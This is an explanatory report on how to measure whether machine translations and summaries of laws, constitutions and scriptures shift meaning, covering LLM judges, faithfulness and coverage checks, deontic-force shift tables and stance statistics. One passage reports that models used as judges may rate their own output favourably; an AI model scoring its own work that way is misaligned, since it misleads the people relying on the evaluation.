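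Annotators also miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the errors marked by professional translators, who followed a more detailed procedure, with those marked on the same translations by annotators for WMT, an annual competition in translation technology. The professionals found 90 percent of the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators found only 21 percent of those the professionals had marked.

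Even experts who follow the same procedure mark different words. For *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues had three professional linguists mark errors independently in 600 English–Russian translations. They used two of the experts as the standard and measured everyone else, human or machine, against them. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of one's marks that match the standard) and recall *R* (the share of the standard's marks that one found):

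F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Who or what marked the errors | F1, all errors | Recall, serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| The third expert | 45.5 | 65.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with an older standard prompt | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with an improved prompt | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| Three models, with their marks combined | 52.1 | 82.0 |

The best automatic method agreed with the two experts more closely than their colleague did. It cost about $1,720 for 10,000 passages, compared with $48,920 for one pass by an expert. But it was tested on ordinary texts in a well-resourced language pair, and the result may not carry over to a statute in Māori.

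### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels another model's output. The researcher gives it instructions, the source and one or two renderings, and asks for a rating, a list of errors or a choice between the two. Unlike BLEU, the judge can spell out what the source and the rendering each allow and compare them, so it can detect that a missing "not" has changed the meaning. How reliably it does this depends on the model, the instructions and the kind of question.

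The gap between the two GPT-5.4 rows in the table comes from their different instructions. The improved prompt was short and included two worked examples chosen to cover many types and degrees of error. In an earlier round with GPT-5.2, Popov and colleagues used examples from ordinary competition annotations, and the judge did slightly worse than with no examples. The successful examples came from linguists who had discussed each case until they agreed. A study of constitutions could similarly use a few clauses that lawyers have worked through together, including some where a change of wording is harmless.

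The choice of model also affects the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more than twice as many errors per passage as the human expert, so a researcher who used it without calibration would find apparent drift almost everywhere.

Automatic raters are generally better at ranking translation systems than at assessing a single passage. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, compared 48 of these raters at the 2025 WMT competition. The first column below shows how well a rater ranked whole systems, and the second shows how often it agreed with people when comparing two translations of the same passage. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but chance agreement in the second column is not 0.5 because ties are allowed.

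| Rater | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (embedding similarity) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (shared sequences of letters) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The control has no access to the source, so it cannot detect whether the source contained a "not". It still did about as well as GPT-4.1 on single passages. Agreement at that level is not evidence that a judge has compared meanings, because a judge could reach it by favoring smooth prose. The organizers were surprised that the simple scores did so well and could not fully explain it. They note that the passages were longer and deliberately harder than in earlier years.

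Newer judges seem to have closed much of this gap, at least for English and Russian. In tests by Popov and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on which of two translations was better 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the third expert. The two studies calculated agreement differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Models used as judges may also favour their own output. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate one another's summaries alongside human ones, and excluded every model's rating of itself. When they included the self-ratings, the order of human and model summaries reversed for some combinations of model and quality being rated. Excluding self-ratings is easy, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the judges share. If most current models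 tend to summarize the assembly clause as "Everyone may assemble peacefully", five of them can all rate that summary as complete despite what it omits.

For a study of systematic drift, this kind of shared bias is worse than random error. If a judge misses lost restrictions more often than lost rights, it will create a false difference between them, whereas missing both equally often would only make a real difference harder to detect. Adding more renderings will make the false result look more certain. Researchers can check for this bias before the study begins by deleting rights from 100 clauses and restrictions from 100 others of similar difficulty, running the judge on all 200, and comparing the two detection rates.

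### Faithfulness and coverage

Summaries need a different kind of test from translations because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Most such tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything the summary says. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim *c* as faithful if an ordinary reader would accept the statement "According to the given doc, c is true."

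Entailment models provide an automatic way to answer this question. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Given two texts, the model estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC applies such a model sentence by sentence, and AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples to produce a single support score. The police clause without its "not" contradicts the source, so a working entailment model will detect the error, a clear improvement on word overlap.

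Current faithfulness checkers are fairly accurate on the material their developers test them on. Si and colleagues compared several on 12 datasets of human-labelled claims, again using F1 averaged over the faithful and unfaithful claims. AlignScore reached 75.6, the 2024 checker MiniCheck 80.7, GPT-5.2 86.1, and their own small specialized model, FaithLens, 86.4. The datasets cover material such as news, meetings and answers to search questions, but none is a collection of laws or scriptures.

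Both summaries of the assembly clause get full marks on a faithfulness test. "Everyone may assemble peacefully" and the power to restrict assembly both appear almost word for word in the source. A more accurate checker would give the same scores, because the fault is in what each summary leaves out.

A coverage test exposes the omission by asking the question in reverse: does the rendering imply the source? The researcher splits each text into atomic claims, which are statements of a single fact or rule, and calculates two shares:

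faithfulness = (claims in the rendering that the source supports) / (claims in the rendering)

coverage = (claims in the source that the rendering supports) / (claims in the source)

The assembly clause contains two claims, and each summary keeps one, so both summaries score 100 percent on faithfulness and 50 percent on coverage. The full results, including those for the police clause, are below.

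| Rendering | Does the source support it? | Does it support all of the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Right only | Yes | No, the restriction is missing |
| Restriction only | Yes | No, the right is missing |
| Police clause without "not" | No | No |
| Police clause without its exception | No | In part |

In the last row, "The police may not disperse an assembly" is a broader ban than the one in the source, so the source does not support it. The broader ban still protects peaceful assemblies, so coverage falls only because the source clause also implies that the police may act against a violent crowd. A checker could easily overlook that implication. Faithfulness may therefore be the more sensitive test for an omitted exception, but only coverage detects the omission of a restriction stated in its own sentence.

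How a researcher splits the text can undo this. If the software divides the police clause into "The police may not disperse an assembly" and "There is an exception for violence", a rendering without the exception matches the first claim and passes as faithful. When a normative text is split, each rule should therefore stay in the same claim as its conditions. Splitting also does little for accuracy. When Si and colleagues split the claims in their datasets before checking them, no checker's average moved by more than about half a point. Splitting is useful in a drift study because it identifies which rule disappeared.

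Several checkers, including FActScore and SAFE, compare atomic claims with outside knowledge such as Wikipedia or web searches. Liu and colleagues defend this approach for general summaries because human writers often add true background that a comparison with the source alone would count as invention. In a summary of a constitution, though, true background can misstate the text. For example, "Everyone may assemble peacefully with a permit" might be true under a local ordinance even though the constitution requires no permit. A drift study should check claims against the source first and label outside information separately.

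Question answering is another way to test coverage. In QuestEval, software writes questions from the source and a second model tries to answer them from the rendering. Asked "On what ground may the law restrict assemblies?", the second model would find no answer in the summary that keeps only the right. Whether the test detects an omission depends on the questions. "May the police disperse a violent assembly?" would reveal a missing exception, but "What may the police not disperse?" probably would not. Lawyers can write their own questions to cover each right, duty and exception.

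Scores within this family often disagree. In *CHI* (2026), Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala cite a comparison in which the average correlation between faithfulness scores was below 0.45. Their own score combines separate checks of names, relations and quantities. Its rankings of 16 summarization systems correlated better with human rankings (0.66) than ROUGE's did (0.53), although 16 systems are too few to draw much from the difference. The score can also miss a simple reversal of meaning, because its check of relations reduces a sentence to subject, verb and object. "Police, disperse, assembly" is the same with or without "not" unless the software records the negation separately.

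Human raters can also score faithfulness and coverage separately. Liu and colleagues asked raters to score informativeness, which is close to coverage, separately from faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Human summaries beat all five models on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. If raters had only been asked which summary was better, their answers would have combined these qualities, and fluent prose could have hidden the missing content.

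Coverage alone still gives the two assembly summaries the same 50 percent. To detect a lean, the researcher has to label the source's claims by type and count how many of each type the summary keeps. If a model summarizes 100 clauses that each contain one right and one restriction, and keeps 90 of the rights and 60 of the restrictions, average coverage is 75 percent, and only the separate counts show the 30-point difference. Human summaries of the same length would again serve as the baseline. Tests of stance and framing measure the direction of a change more directly.

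### JUDGEBERT and legal meaning

General scores treat two phrases as equivalent if ordinary speakers do. Under Quebec's road safety law, a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", because an automobile cannot run on human power. Swapping the words in an insurance policy changes what it covers, but an embedding model would probably place them close together. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) tried to score legal meaning directly, which they define as how well a text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

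The FrJUDGE dataset contains 297 short French passages from standard Quebec insurance forms, each with a simplification by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students rated every pair from 1 to 10. Each student first decided whether the simplification was accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or wrong (1), then started from the top of that range and took off a point for each error. Errors included invented facts, omissions, inconsistent terms and confusions such as a reversed duty.

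The researchers then trained a French language model to predict the average of the five ratings. On passages not used in training, its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the students' average. The correlation was 0.46 for BERTScore, 0.19 for a fill-in-the-blank test of coverage and −0.05 for QuestEval. BERTScore also rated 82 percent of the simplifications higher than the students did, and overrating is more dangerous than underrating for someone relying on a policy. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the rival scores were built for English.

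A second version of JUDGEBERT reached 0.97, but most of the improvement seems to come from easy pairs. The researchers had added 594 of these pairs, in which the two texts were either identical or unrelated, and tested the scores on a mixture of easy and real cases. BERTScore, which they had not retrained, rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same mixture. The additional training did fix a fault in JUDGEBERT. The first version failed to give identical texts full marks or unrelated texts a zero, and the second did both every time.

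Neither version of JUDGEBERT ever rated a simplification higher than the students did. This looks odd, because a model trained to predict an average would normally give some ratings that are too high and others that are too low. Anyone who adopts JUDGEBERT should check whether the pattern holds on new data.

The students' disagreement is a deeper problem. Krippendorff's alpha for legal meaning was 0.10, far below what the Swiss legal experts reached. Three of the students were lenient, and the other two more often gave the lowest score. If one reader gives a simplification 10 and another gives it 1, the average is 5.5, which neither of them gave. JUDGEBERT learned to predict such averages. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract. The researchers have not tested the model outside insurance.

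A simplification loses one point on this scale for dropping an exception and also loses one point for using a term inconsistently. The students' error labels, which distinguish an omission from a reversal, may therefore be more useful for studying drift than the single number JUDGEBERT predicts.

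## Checking obligations, permissions and prohibitions

The law students who rated insurance clauses for JUDGEBERT marked reversed duties and omissions, but their labels did not record whether a duty had become stronger or weaker. To measure that, a researcher has to write down what each clause requires in the source and in the translation or summary, then count the differences.

### Labelling each clause

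The first step is to split the source into single rules, keeping each rule's conditions and exceptions attached. For example, this invented provision contains two rules: "The Minister shall publish each decision within 30 days, unless publication would endanger a person, and may remove names."

| Label | Publishing | Removing names |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer (whom the rule addresses) | The Minister | The Minister |
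| Action | Publish each decision | Remove names |
| Deontic force | Obligation | Permission |
| Condition | Within 30 days | None stated |
| Exception | Publication would endanger a person | None stated |

A translation or summary can preserve the force of a rule but change other parts of it. For example, "Publication of each decision within 30 days is mandatory" preserves the obligation but omits the exception and the person who must publish.

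The label also depends on which party it describes. In *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) collected separate labels for each party in 7,092 sentences from 23 leases. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. Their six types are obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation and no entitlement. About a quarter of the sentences expressed none of these for the party in question and were labeled "none". In a constitution the two parties are often the State and the citizen, so wording that weakens one party's duty also weakens the other's right.

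People who have not seen the source should label the rendering, because someone who has just marked a clause as an obligation will tend to find an obligation in its translation too. The researcher should shuffle machine and human renderings together, as with the Galen translations. Once the source and the rendering are both labeled, the researcher compares the labels clause by clause, and bilingual experts check every mismatch against both texts.

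That last check is essential because a labelling mistake looks exactly like a shift. In *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), three people independently labelled 50 university rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Agreement between pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was between 0.83 and 0.87. That is excellent by the usual standards, but given the mix of labels in the sample, it means each pair disagreed on 8 to 10 percent of the rules. At that rate, two annotators labelling the same 200 clauses would produce 16 to 20 apparent shifts. The crowd workers who labelled the leases agreed less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, just under the minimum for tentative conclusions. A sensible control is to have two teams label the same part of the source text and report how many apparent shifts result.

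### "Shall", "may" and "may not"

Annotators cannot rely on modal verbs alone. "Shall" accounted for 44.6 percent of the words and phrases that signalled force in the leases, and it marked entitlements and the absence of a duty as well as obligations. For example, "Landlord shall not enter the premises" is a prohibition, but "Landlord shall not be liable" exempts the landlord from liability. About a fifth of the marked phrases, such as "agrees" or "is responsible for", had no modal verb.

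Boginskaya (2021), in *A Contrastive Study of Deontic Modality in Parallel Texts*, notes that drafters also use "shall" to refer to the future, and sometimes only to make a sentence sound legal. A translation or summary can drop this last kind of "shall" without changing the meaning.

"May" grants permission in "A party may appeal" and expresses a possibility in "Costs may rise". "May not" normally forbids in a statute, but in everyday English "the court may not agree" is a prediction. A translator who confuses the two can turn a prohibition into a prediction. Even careful annotators misread "may". An audit of the university rules found 12 rules wrongly labelled as permissions. Ten were obligations in which "may" expressed possibility, and two were prohibitions worded with "may not".

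The labelling guide should settle such cases in advance, with examples from the kind of text under study. Labelling rules written for leases will not cover a constitution, and rules written for English will not cover a French translation.

### Obligation without modal verbs

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows how little the verbs in two language versions of a text need to match. Boginskaya compared the English, French and Russian versions. This report adds the literal translations in the last column.

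| Article | English | French | French, literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People "should act" in a spirit of brotherhood | *doivent agir* | must act |
| 2 | Everyone "is entitled to" the declared rights | *peut se prévaloir de* | can invoke |
| 16 | Marriage "shall be entered into only with" consent | *ne peut être conclu qu'avec* | cannot be concluded except with |
| 21 | The people's will "shall be the basis" of government | *est le fondement* | is the basis |

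Only Article 1 seems to differ in force. It is a recommendation in English but an obligation in French, and the Russian text is as strong as the French. In each of the other three rows, the versions express much the same rule with different grammar. A program that counted verbs would get this badly wrong, because the English text has 27 instances of "shall" while the French has only eight of *devoir* ("must").

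Labelling the whole rule is safer than labelling only its verb, because a small word can change the rule's meaning. The Russian version of Article 16 says that marriage "may be concluded only" with consent. Boginskaya classes the verb as permissive, but "only" means the clause forbids marriage without consent.

In Arabic, a plain present-tense verb can express a constitutional duty. *AI-Driven Analysis of Modality in the English Translation of the Iraqi Constitution* (Nasser and Fathi, 2026) examines the translation by the United Nations' Office for Constitutional Support. The Arabic literally reads "the State guarantees the protection of motherhood", but the English has "shall guarantee". The duty of senior officials to give up any other citizenship is expressed with a preposition, roughly "upon whoever holds the post", which the translators rendered as "must". In one place, however, they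 kept the present tense, so the Constitution "guarantees" the Islamic identity of most Iraqis.

If a model translated all of these clauses in the present tense, an annotator who treated "shall" as the only sign of duty would wrongly report that it had erased obligations throughout the constitution. It would also be a mistake to treat every "shall" as a duty. The article stating that the Council of Representatives "shall be composed of" a certain number of members sets up an institution and imposes no duty on anyone, so it belongs under "none" or a separate label for definitions.

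Nasser and Fathi gave an AI system a standard classification of translation shifts and used it for the first pass. It labelled the noun "freedom" as the marker of permission in one article, and they corrected this to the Arabic preposition meaning "to" or "for". Their published table still pairs an Arabic clause on freedom of movement with an English one on religious rites. An automatic comparison of mismatched clauses can produce any kind of shift, so someone has to check the alignment before counting the shifts.

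### A shift table for 200 clauses

Once the labels are reliable, the comparison fits in a small table. In this invented example, a model has translated each of 200 clauses of a statute once. The rows show each clause's force in the source, and the columns show its force in the translation.

| Source | Obligation | Recommendation | Permission | Prohibition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 85 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
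| Recommendation | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Permission | 4 | 1 | 55 | 0 | 60 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The 185 clauses on the diagonal kept their force. A shift counts as "stronger" if it leaves the bearer less free and "weaker" if it leaves the bearer freer. Nine clauses became stronger: four recommendations and four permissions became obligations, and one permission became a recommendation. Six clauses became weaker, including a prohibition that became a permission.

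The translation has therefore changed the law in 15 places, or 7.5 percent of the clauses.

Whether the changes lean one way is a separate matter, and a sign test addresses it. If a shift were equally likely to go either way, the number of stronger ones among 15 would behave like heads in 15 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to six is

*p* = 2 × [C(15,9) + C(15,10) + … + C(15,15)] / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.61

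where C(15,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* shifts out of 15. A split like this is what chance would usually produce, so the test gives no evidence of a direction.

It gives little evidence against one either. With 15 shifts, only a split of at least 12 to 3 would reach the conventional 5 percent threshold. If the model strengthened clauses twice as often as it weakened them, a split that uneven would occur only about a fifth of the time. The test also assumes that the shifts are independent. If a statute repeats "The Minister may by order" forty times and the model changes it the same way each time, the test counts one pattern as forty separate shifts. The researcher should therefore count a repeated formula once or group the clauses that share it.

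A nearly even split between strengthened and weakened clauses can also hide a shift in values that favours one party. Suppose the nine strengthened clauses all bind citizens and the six weakened ones all bind the State. All 15 changes then favour the State, and the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about 0.00006, so the bearer needs a separate label. The researcher must choose the grouping before looking at the results, because trying enough groupings will eventually produce one that looks striking.

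### How often human translators change the force

A rate of 7.5 percent is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *Deontic Modality in English-Thai Legislative Translation* (Satthachai and Kenny, 2019) provides one from 25 international treaties that people translated into Thai. The Thai versions have no legal force, but officials use them.

The translators' wording varied widely. They used the Thai verb that Satthachai and Kenny regard as the closest equivalent of "shall" for only 11 percent of 320 sampled instances. Half became sentences without a modal verb, either plain statements or a causative construction that conveys a command. Satthachai and Kenny count most of this as legitimate variation, and they find it hard to rank the plain statements by strength. They judged that 4.9 percent of all the modals they examined became stronger and 2.3 percent became weaker.

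Those percentages correspond to 32 stronger and 15 weaker shifts among 659 instances. A sign test on them gives a *p* of about 0.02, but the totals cannot establish whether shifts lean toward stronger or weaker obligations, because Satthachai and Kenny sampled the modals unevenly. They checked every "should" in the treaties but only a tenth of the instances of "shall", which is by far the most common modal and accounts for nearly all the weakening they found. If each sample is scaled up to the full number of instances, the treaties would contain roughly 150 weakened modals and 90 strengthened ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on 15 weakened instances of "shall" and nine strengthened instances of "may".

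"Shall" is at the top of the scale, so a translation can only preserve or weaken it, while "may" can only be preserved or strengthened unless the translator drops the permission. A text full of duties therefore gives any translator, human or model, more chances to weaken the wording than to strengthen it, so researchers should report each row of the shift table separately and compare the model's translations with human translations of the same clauses.

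Satthachai and Kenny also cite a smaller study of the English translation of a Croatian maritime plan, where seven of 113 modals became stronger and two became weaker, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). Human translators evidently change the force of some clauses, but neither study shows that they generally strengthen or generally weaken it. Other language pairs may differ. Boginskaya cites research on Chinese law which found that translators into English tended to choose weaker modals than those in the original.

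### Tests of models on legal translation

The most direct comparison of a language model with human translators is a Hong Kong study, *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026), which compared GPT-4's translations of 50 court judgments with human translations of the same judgments. GPT-4 kept the basic patterns of modality and generally followed the norms of legal translation, but it made more modality shifts than the human translators and used a narrower range of modal expressions.

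GPT-4 dates from 2023 and OpenAI has replaced it several times, so the result is a reason to test current models, not evidence of how they behave. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 changed more duties, because Su and colleagues counted shifts in category, value (how strong the expression is) and orientation (roughly, whether the writer presents a judgment as personal or objective). Changing "I consider that the claim must fail" to "the claim must fail", for example, shifts only the orientation. Judgments also contain many statements about what probably happened, which impose no duties. And a larger number of shifts could be evenly split between stronger and weaker expressions.

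The narrower range is more worrying for statutes. A translator who uses one English phrase for several Chinese ones may erase a distinction that the drafters intended, like the one between "give effect to" and "take into account" in New Zealand's treaty clauses. Labelling only the force of each phrase would miss this, since all of the phrases state obligations, so the researcher also has to compare the actions they require.

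Much larger tests exist for general translation quality. On paragraphs of Swiss statutes, Niklaus and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored 91.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.7 and MADLAD-400-7B, a dedicated translation model, 85.1. On summaries of court decisions, o1 scored 93.5 and MADLAD 80.5. GPT-4o scored the translations using a version of the MQM scheme. Newer models have superseded all of these, but even then general-purpose models were at least as good as dedicated ones.

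Like other MQM totals, these scores do not show how often "may" became "shall". The Swiss collection would suit a shift table very well, but one cannot be built from the published scores.

### Models as labellers

Labelling thousands of clauses by hand is expensive, so researchers will want a model to do it. Kaewsawee and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 443 rules from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. It labelled 86.9 percent of them correctly, but its errors were unevenly distributed.

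| True label | Rules | Correctly labelled | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 290 | 94% |
| Permission | 75 | 49 | 65% |
| Prohibition | 60 | 46 | 77% |

The model labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. If people labelled the source and this model labelled the translation, a perfect translation of those 75 permissions would appear to contain 22 strengthened clauses. Having the model label both texts would help by cancelling some of its errors, but only where the wording of both texts leads to the same error.

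The same model almost never identified permissions in a set of 200 lease clauses, with an F1 score of 0.038 out of 1 for permissions. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute this to the phrase "shall be entitled to", which the model labelled as an obligation because of the "shall". If a translator changed "may use the garden" to "shall be entitled to use the garden", the tenant's position would hardly change, but the model would label the new clause as an obligation.

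A simpler program that learned from word counts did slightly better than Mistral on the university rules, with 90.3 percent correct. It had trained on labelled rules from the same institution, and its advantage disappeared on the leases. Current frontier models are much more capable than a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 and may avoid these mistakes. The experiment still shows the need to check a labeller's accuracy for each type of rule, on the kind of text under study.

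### How models write and read words of obligation

In their own writing, models also use these words differently than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared text by people and models across several genres. The rates below are averages for two collections, one of narratives based on news articles and one of answers to questions. The models were GPT-4o and older versions of ChatGPT.

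| Uses per 10,000 words | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| "have to" | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| "should" | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| "need to" | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| "must" | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The overall shortfall appeared in models from more than one developer. In short stories written from the same 150 prompts, people used a set of seven such expressions 25.7 times per 10,000 words, GPT-4o 7.6 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 9.7 times. In a collection of personal advice, all 11 models also used them less often than people did. Hart and colleagues suggest that models have learned the habits of formal, edited prose, where "have to" is less common than in conversation.

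The study does not support the conclusion that models will soften the obligations in a law they translate. Its models were writing freely, with no source text to preserve, so a story with fewer uses of "have to" may contain fewer duties. The counts also include sentences such as "she must be tired", which express a guess. The list of expressions leaves out "shall" and "may", the two most common modals in the treaties that Satthachai and Kenny studied.

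Even if the habit carried over into translation, it might not weaken any clause. A model that writes "must" instead of "have to" keeps the obligation and makes the style more formal. Checking whether the force has changed requires a shift table built from renderings of the same clauses.

Experiments on how models read these words suggest the opposite. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to" to everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars". They then asked several models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning it expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2 percent of the plain sentences and 98 percent of the altered ones as deontic. The added words affected people's judgments less. When 100 participants rated how far such sentences implied an obligation, "must" raised their average from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5, while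 GPT-4o's average rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. "I must play with the boy's cars" has the grammatical form of an obligation, and a linguist might reasonably call it deontic. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. The added word still affected several other models' answers. Giving six models four worked examples and an instruction to reason first also reduced the average share of everyday sentences they misread, from 88 to 28 percent.

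For legal texts, how models interpret "should" matters more than how they interpret "must", because "must" usually does impose a duty in a statute. On average, models judged that adding "should" to an everyday sentence created an obligation 79 percent of the time, close to the 86 percent for "must". A labeller that treats the two words almost alike could miss a translation that changes "must" to "should", which is one of the most important changes to catch when studying deontic force.

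Translating a clause involves both reading and writing, so both habits could affect the result. Over-reading would strengthen recommendations, while a reluctance to write "should" could either strengthen them to "must" or weaken them to plain statements. To separate these effects, researchers could invent sets of clauses that are identical except for "must", "should" or "may", have the model translate each version many times, and ask people to label the results. If "should" often became an obligation while "must" almost never became a recommendation, the model would be strengthening the law, even if it rarely used either word in stories.

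## Testing whether translations shift stance or values in one direction

A translation can preserve the strength of every duty and still change the values the text expresses. If a constitution's preamble honours a "liberation struggle" and the translation calls it an "insurgency", the obligations are unchanged, so a shift table for deontic force would show no difference. To find such changes, a researcher needs to label values and test whether the labels shift in one direction more often than the other. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from news, speeches and short test sentences, not from constitutions or scriptures.

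### Labels for stance and values

A stance label records whether a text is for, against or neutral toward a chosen target, such as "communities should hold rights". Stance differs from sentiment, which is the emotional tone of the wording. For example, "Thankfully, the court struck down the ban" is positive in tone but opposes the ban.

Other schemes come from psychology and survey research. Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, among them tradition, security, self-direction and benevolence, and arranged them in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Moral foundations theory sorts moral appeals into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family and politics. Its researchers place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from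 concern with survival to self-expression.

The table shows all four applied to the invented translation from the first section, which turned "Every community may keep its customs" into "Every person may keep the customs of their community".

| Scheme | What it assumes | What a coder might record |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | The chosen target captures what matters | From "for" to "neutral" on communities holding rights |
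| Schwartz's values | Ten motives of individual people also describe texts | Tradition stays, self-direction appears |
| Moral foundations | Moral wording reveals which intuition a text appeals to | Loyalty to the group weakens |
| World Values Survey | A text can answer a question written for a person | A small move toward self-expression |

A stance label is the easiest to test, but it only measures stance toward one chosen target. The broader schemes can detect changes nobody predicted, though they don't fit every text. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used Schwartz's values to code the lessons that readers draw from stories, and they caution that both his list and moral foundations may leave out some of these lessons. For example, a scriptural rule about ritual purity fits the moral foundation "sanctity" well but doesn't clearly match any of Schwartz's ten values.

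The survey is the hardest to apply to a text. Researchers mostly use it and similar surveys to question models directly, with conflicting results. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) reviews three such experiments. In one, models gave Western answers whether the questions were in English, Russian, Chinese or Turkish. In another, the language strongly influenced the answers, and in the third its influence depended on the question. Two of the three used machine-translated questions, so a stance shift in the translation could have changed the answers.

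With these schemes too, disagreement between annotators can look like a shift. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) shows how to separate the two. Its test items are pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 items in the original English and matched the existing labels only 71 percent of the time on average. Agreement on the Burmese translations was somewhat lower, and only that extra gap suggests a change in meaning. Assigning value labels takes at least as much judgment, so those labels also need a baseline from untranslated text, whether people or a model assign them.

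Bilingual annotators can also compare the two texts directly. For *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024), annotators marked whether a machine translation contained more, less or the same amount of stereotype as the English. This records the direction of a shift, which a general rating of faithfulness leaves out. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), native speakers gave 90 percent of Chinese translations and 79 percent of Japanese ones the top mark for keeping the meaning of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped texts, but we can't tell from these marks which way the remaining translations shifted.

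### Counting the moves each way

Suppose a researcher labels 200 opinion pieces before and after translation, with these invented results.

| | Favourable after | Unfavourable after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable before | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Unfavourable before | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total after | 92 | 108 | 200 |

McNemar's test ignores the 158 pieces that kept their label and compares the two kinds of change. If *b* texts moved one way and *c* the other,

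χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7

When moves in either direction are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time and reaches 7.7 about 0.5 percent of the time. The test is a large-sample version of the sign test used for the shift table, which gives 0.8 percent for the same data. If 21 pieces had moved each way, the statistic would be zero even though the translation had reversed the stance of 42 pieces, or 21 percent, so a study should always report the rate of change beside the test. It should also report the size of the net change, which here is a fall of nine percentage points in the share of favourable texts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15.

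Another common choice, the two-proportion Z-test, compares the share of favourable texts before (55 percent) and after (46 percent) as though they came from unrelated collections:

z = (0.55 − 0.46) / √(2 × 0.505 × 0.495 / 200) ≈ 1.8

This falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The same data pass the other test but fail the Z-test, which does not use information about which translation belongs to which source. The Z-test is more useful when translations and sources are not paired.

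McNemar's test can indicate a lean where none exists if most of the sources share a stance. Suppose a model reverses one text in ten, whatever its stance. Given 180 favourable texts and 20 unfavourable ones, it will reverse 18 favourable texts and two unfavourable ones, and the statistic will be 12.8, although the model treats both kinds alike. Balancing the sources or comparing the rates of change avoids this problem. In the table above, 27 percent of favourable texts changed and 13 percent of unfavourable ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time, so the lean remains when the rates are compared.

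Testing many languages also creates false alarms. With 20 independent language directions and a 5 percent significance threshold, a model with no lean has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test.

### When the classifier causes the shift

Studies of thousands of texts rely on a classifier, a program that labels each text, which may work better in one language than in another. Suppose 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable English texts are translated perfectly into Finnish. The classifier labels all the English texts correctly, but in Finnish it mistakes 20 favourable texts for unfavourable ones and five unfavourable texts for favourable ones. McNemar's statistic is then (20 − 5)² / 25 = 9, which indicates a clearly significant shift even though the translations did not change the stance of any text.

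The risk of mistaking classifier error for drift is probably greatest between culturally distant languages, where researchers most expect to find drift. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer* covers more than 300 training runs with seven multilingual models and five languages. Sentiment classifiers trained on one language performed worse on another as the cultural distance between the two increased, even after controlling for other differences.

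The most direct control is to run the same classifier on human translations of the same texts. If those also split 20 to five, the result gives no evidence that the machine translations lean more than the human ones. Either the classifier is wrong or the human translators lean the same way, and bilingual readers can determine which by checking the 25 texts.

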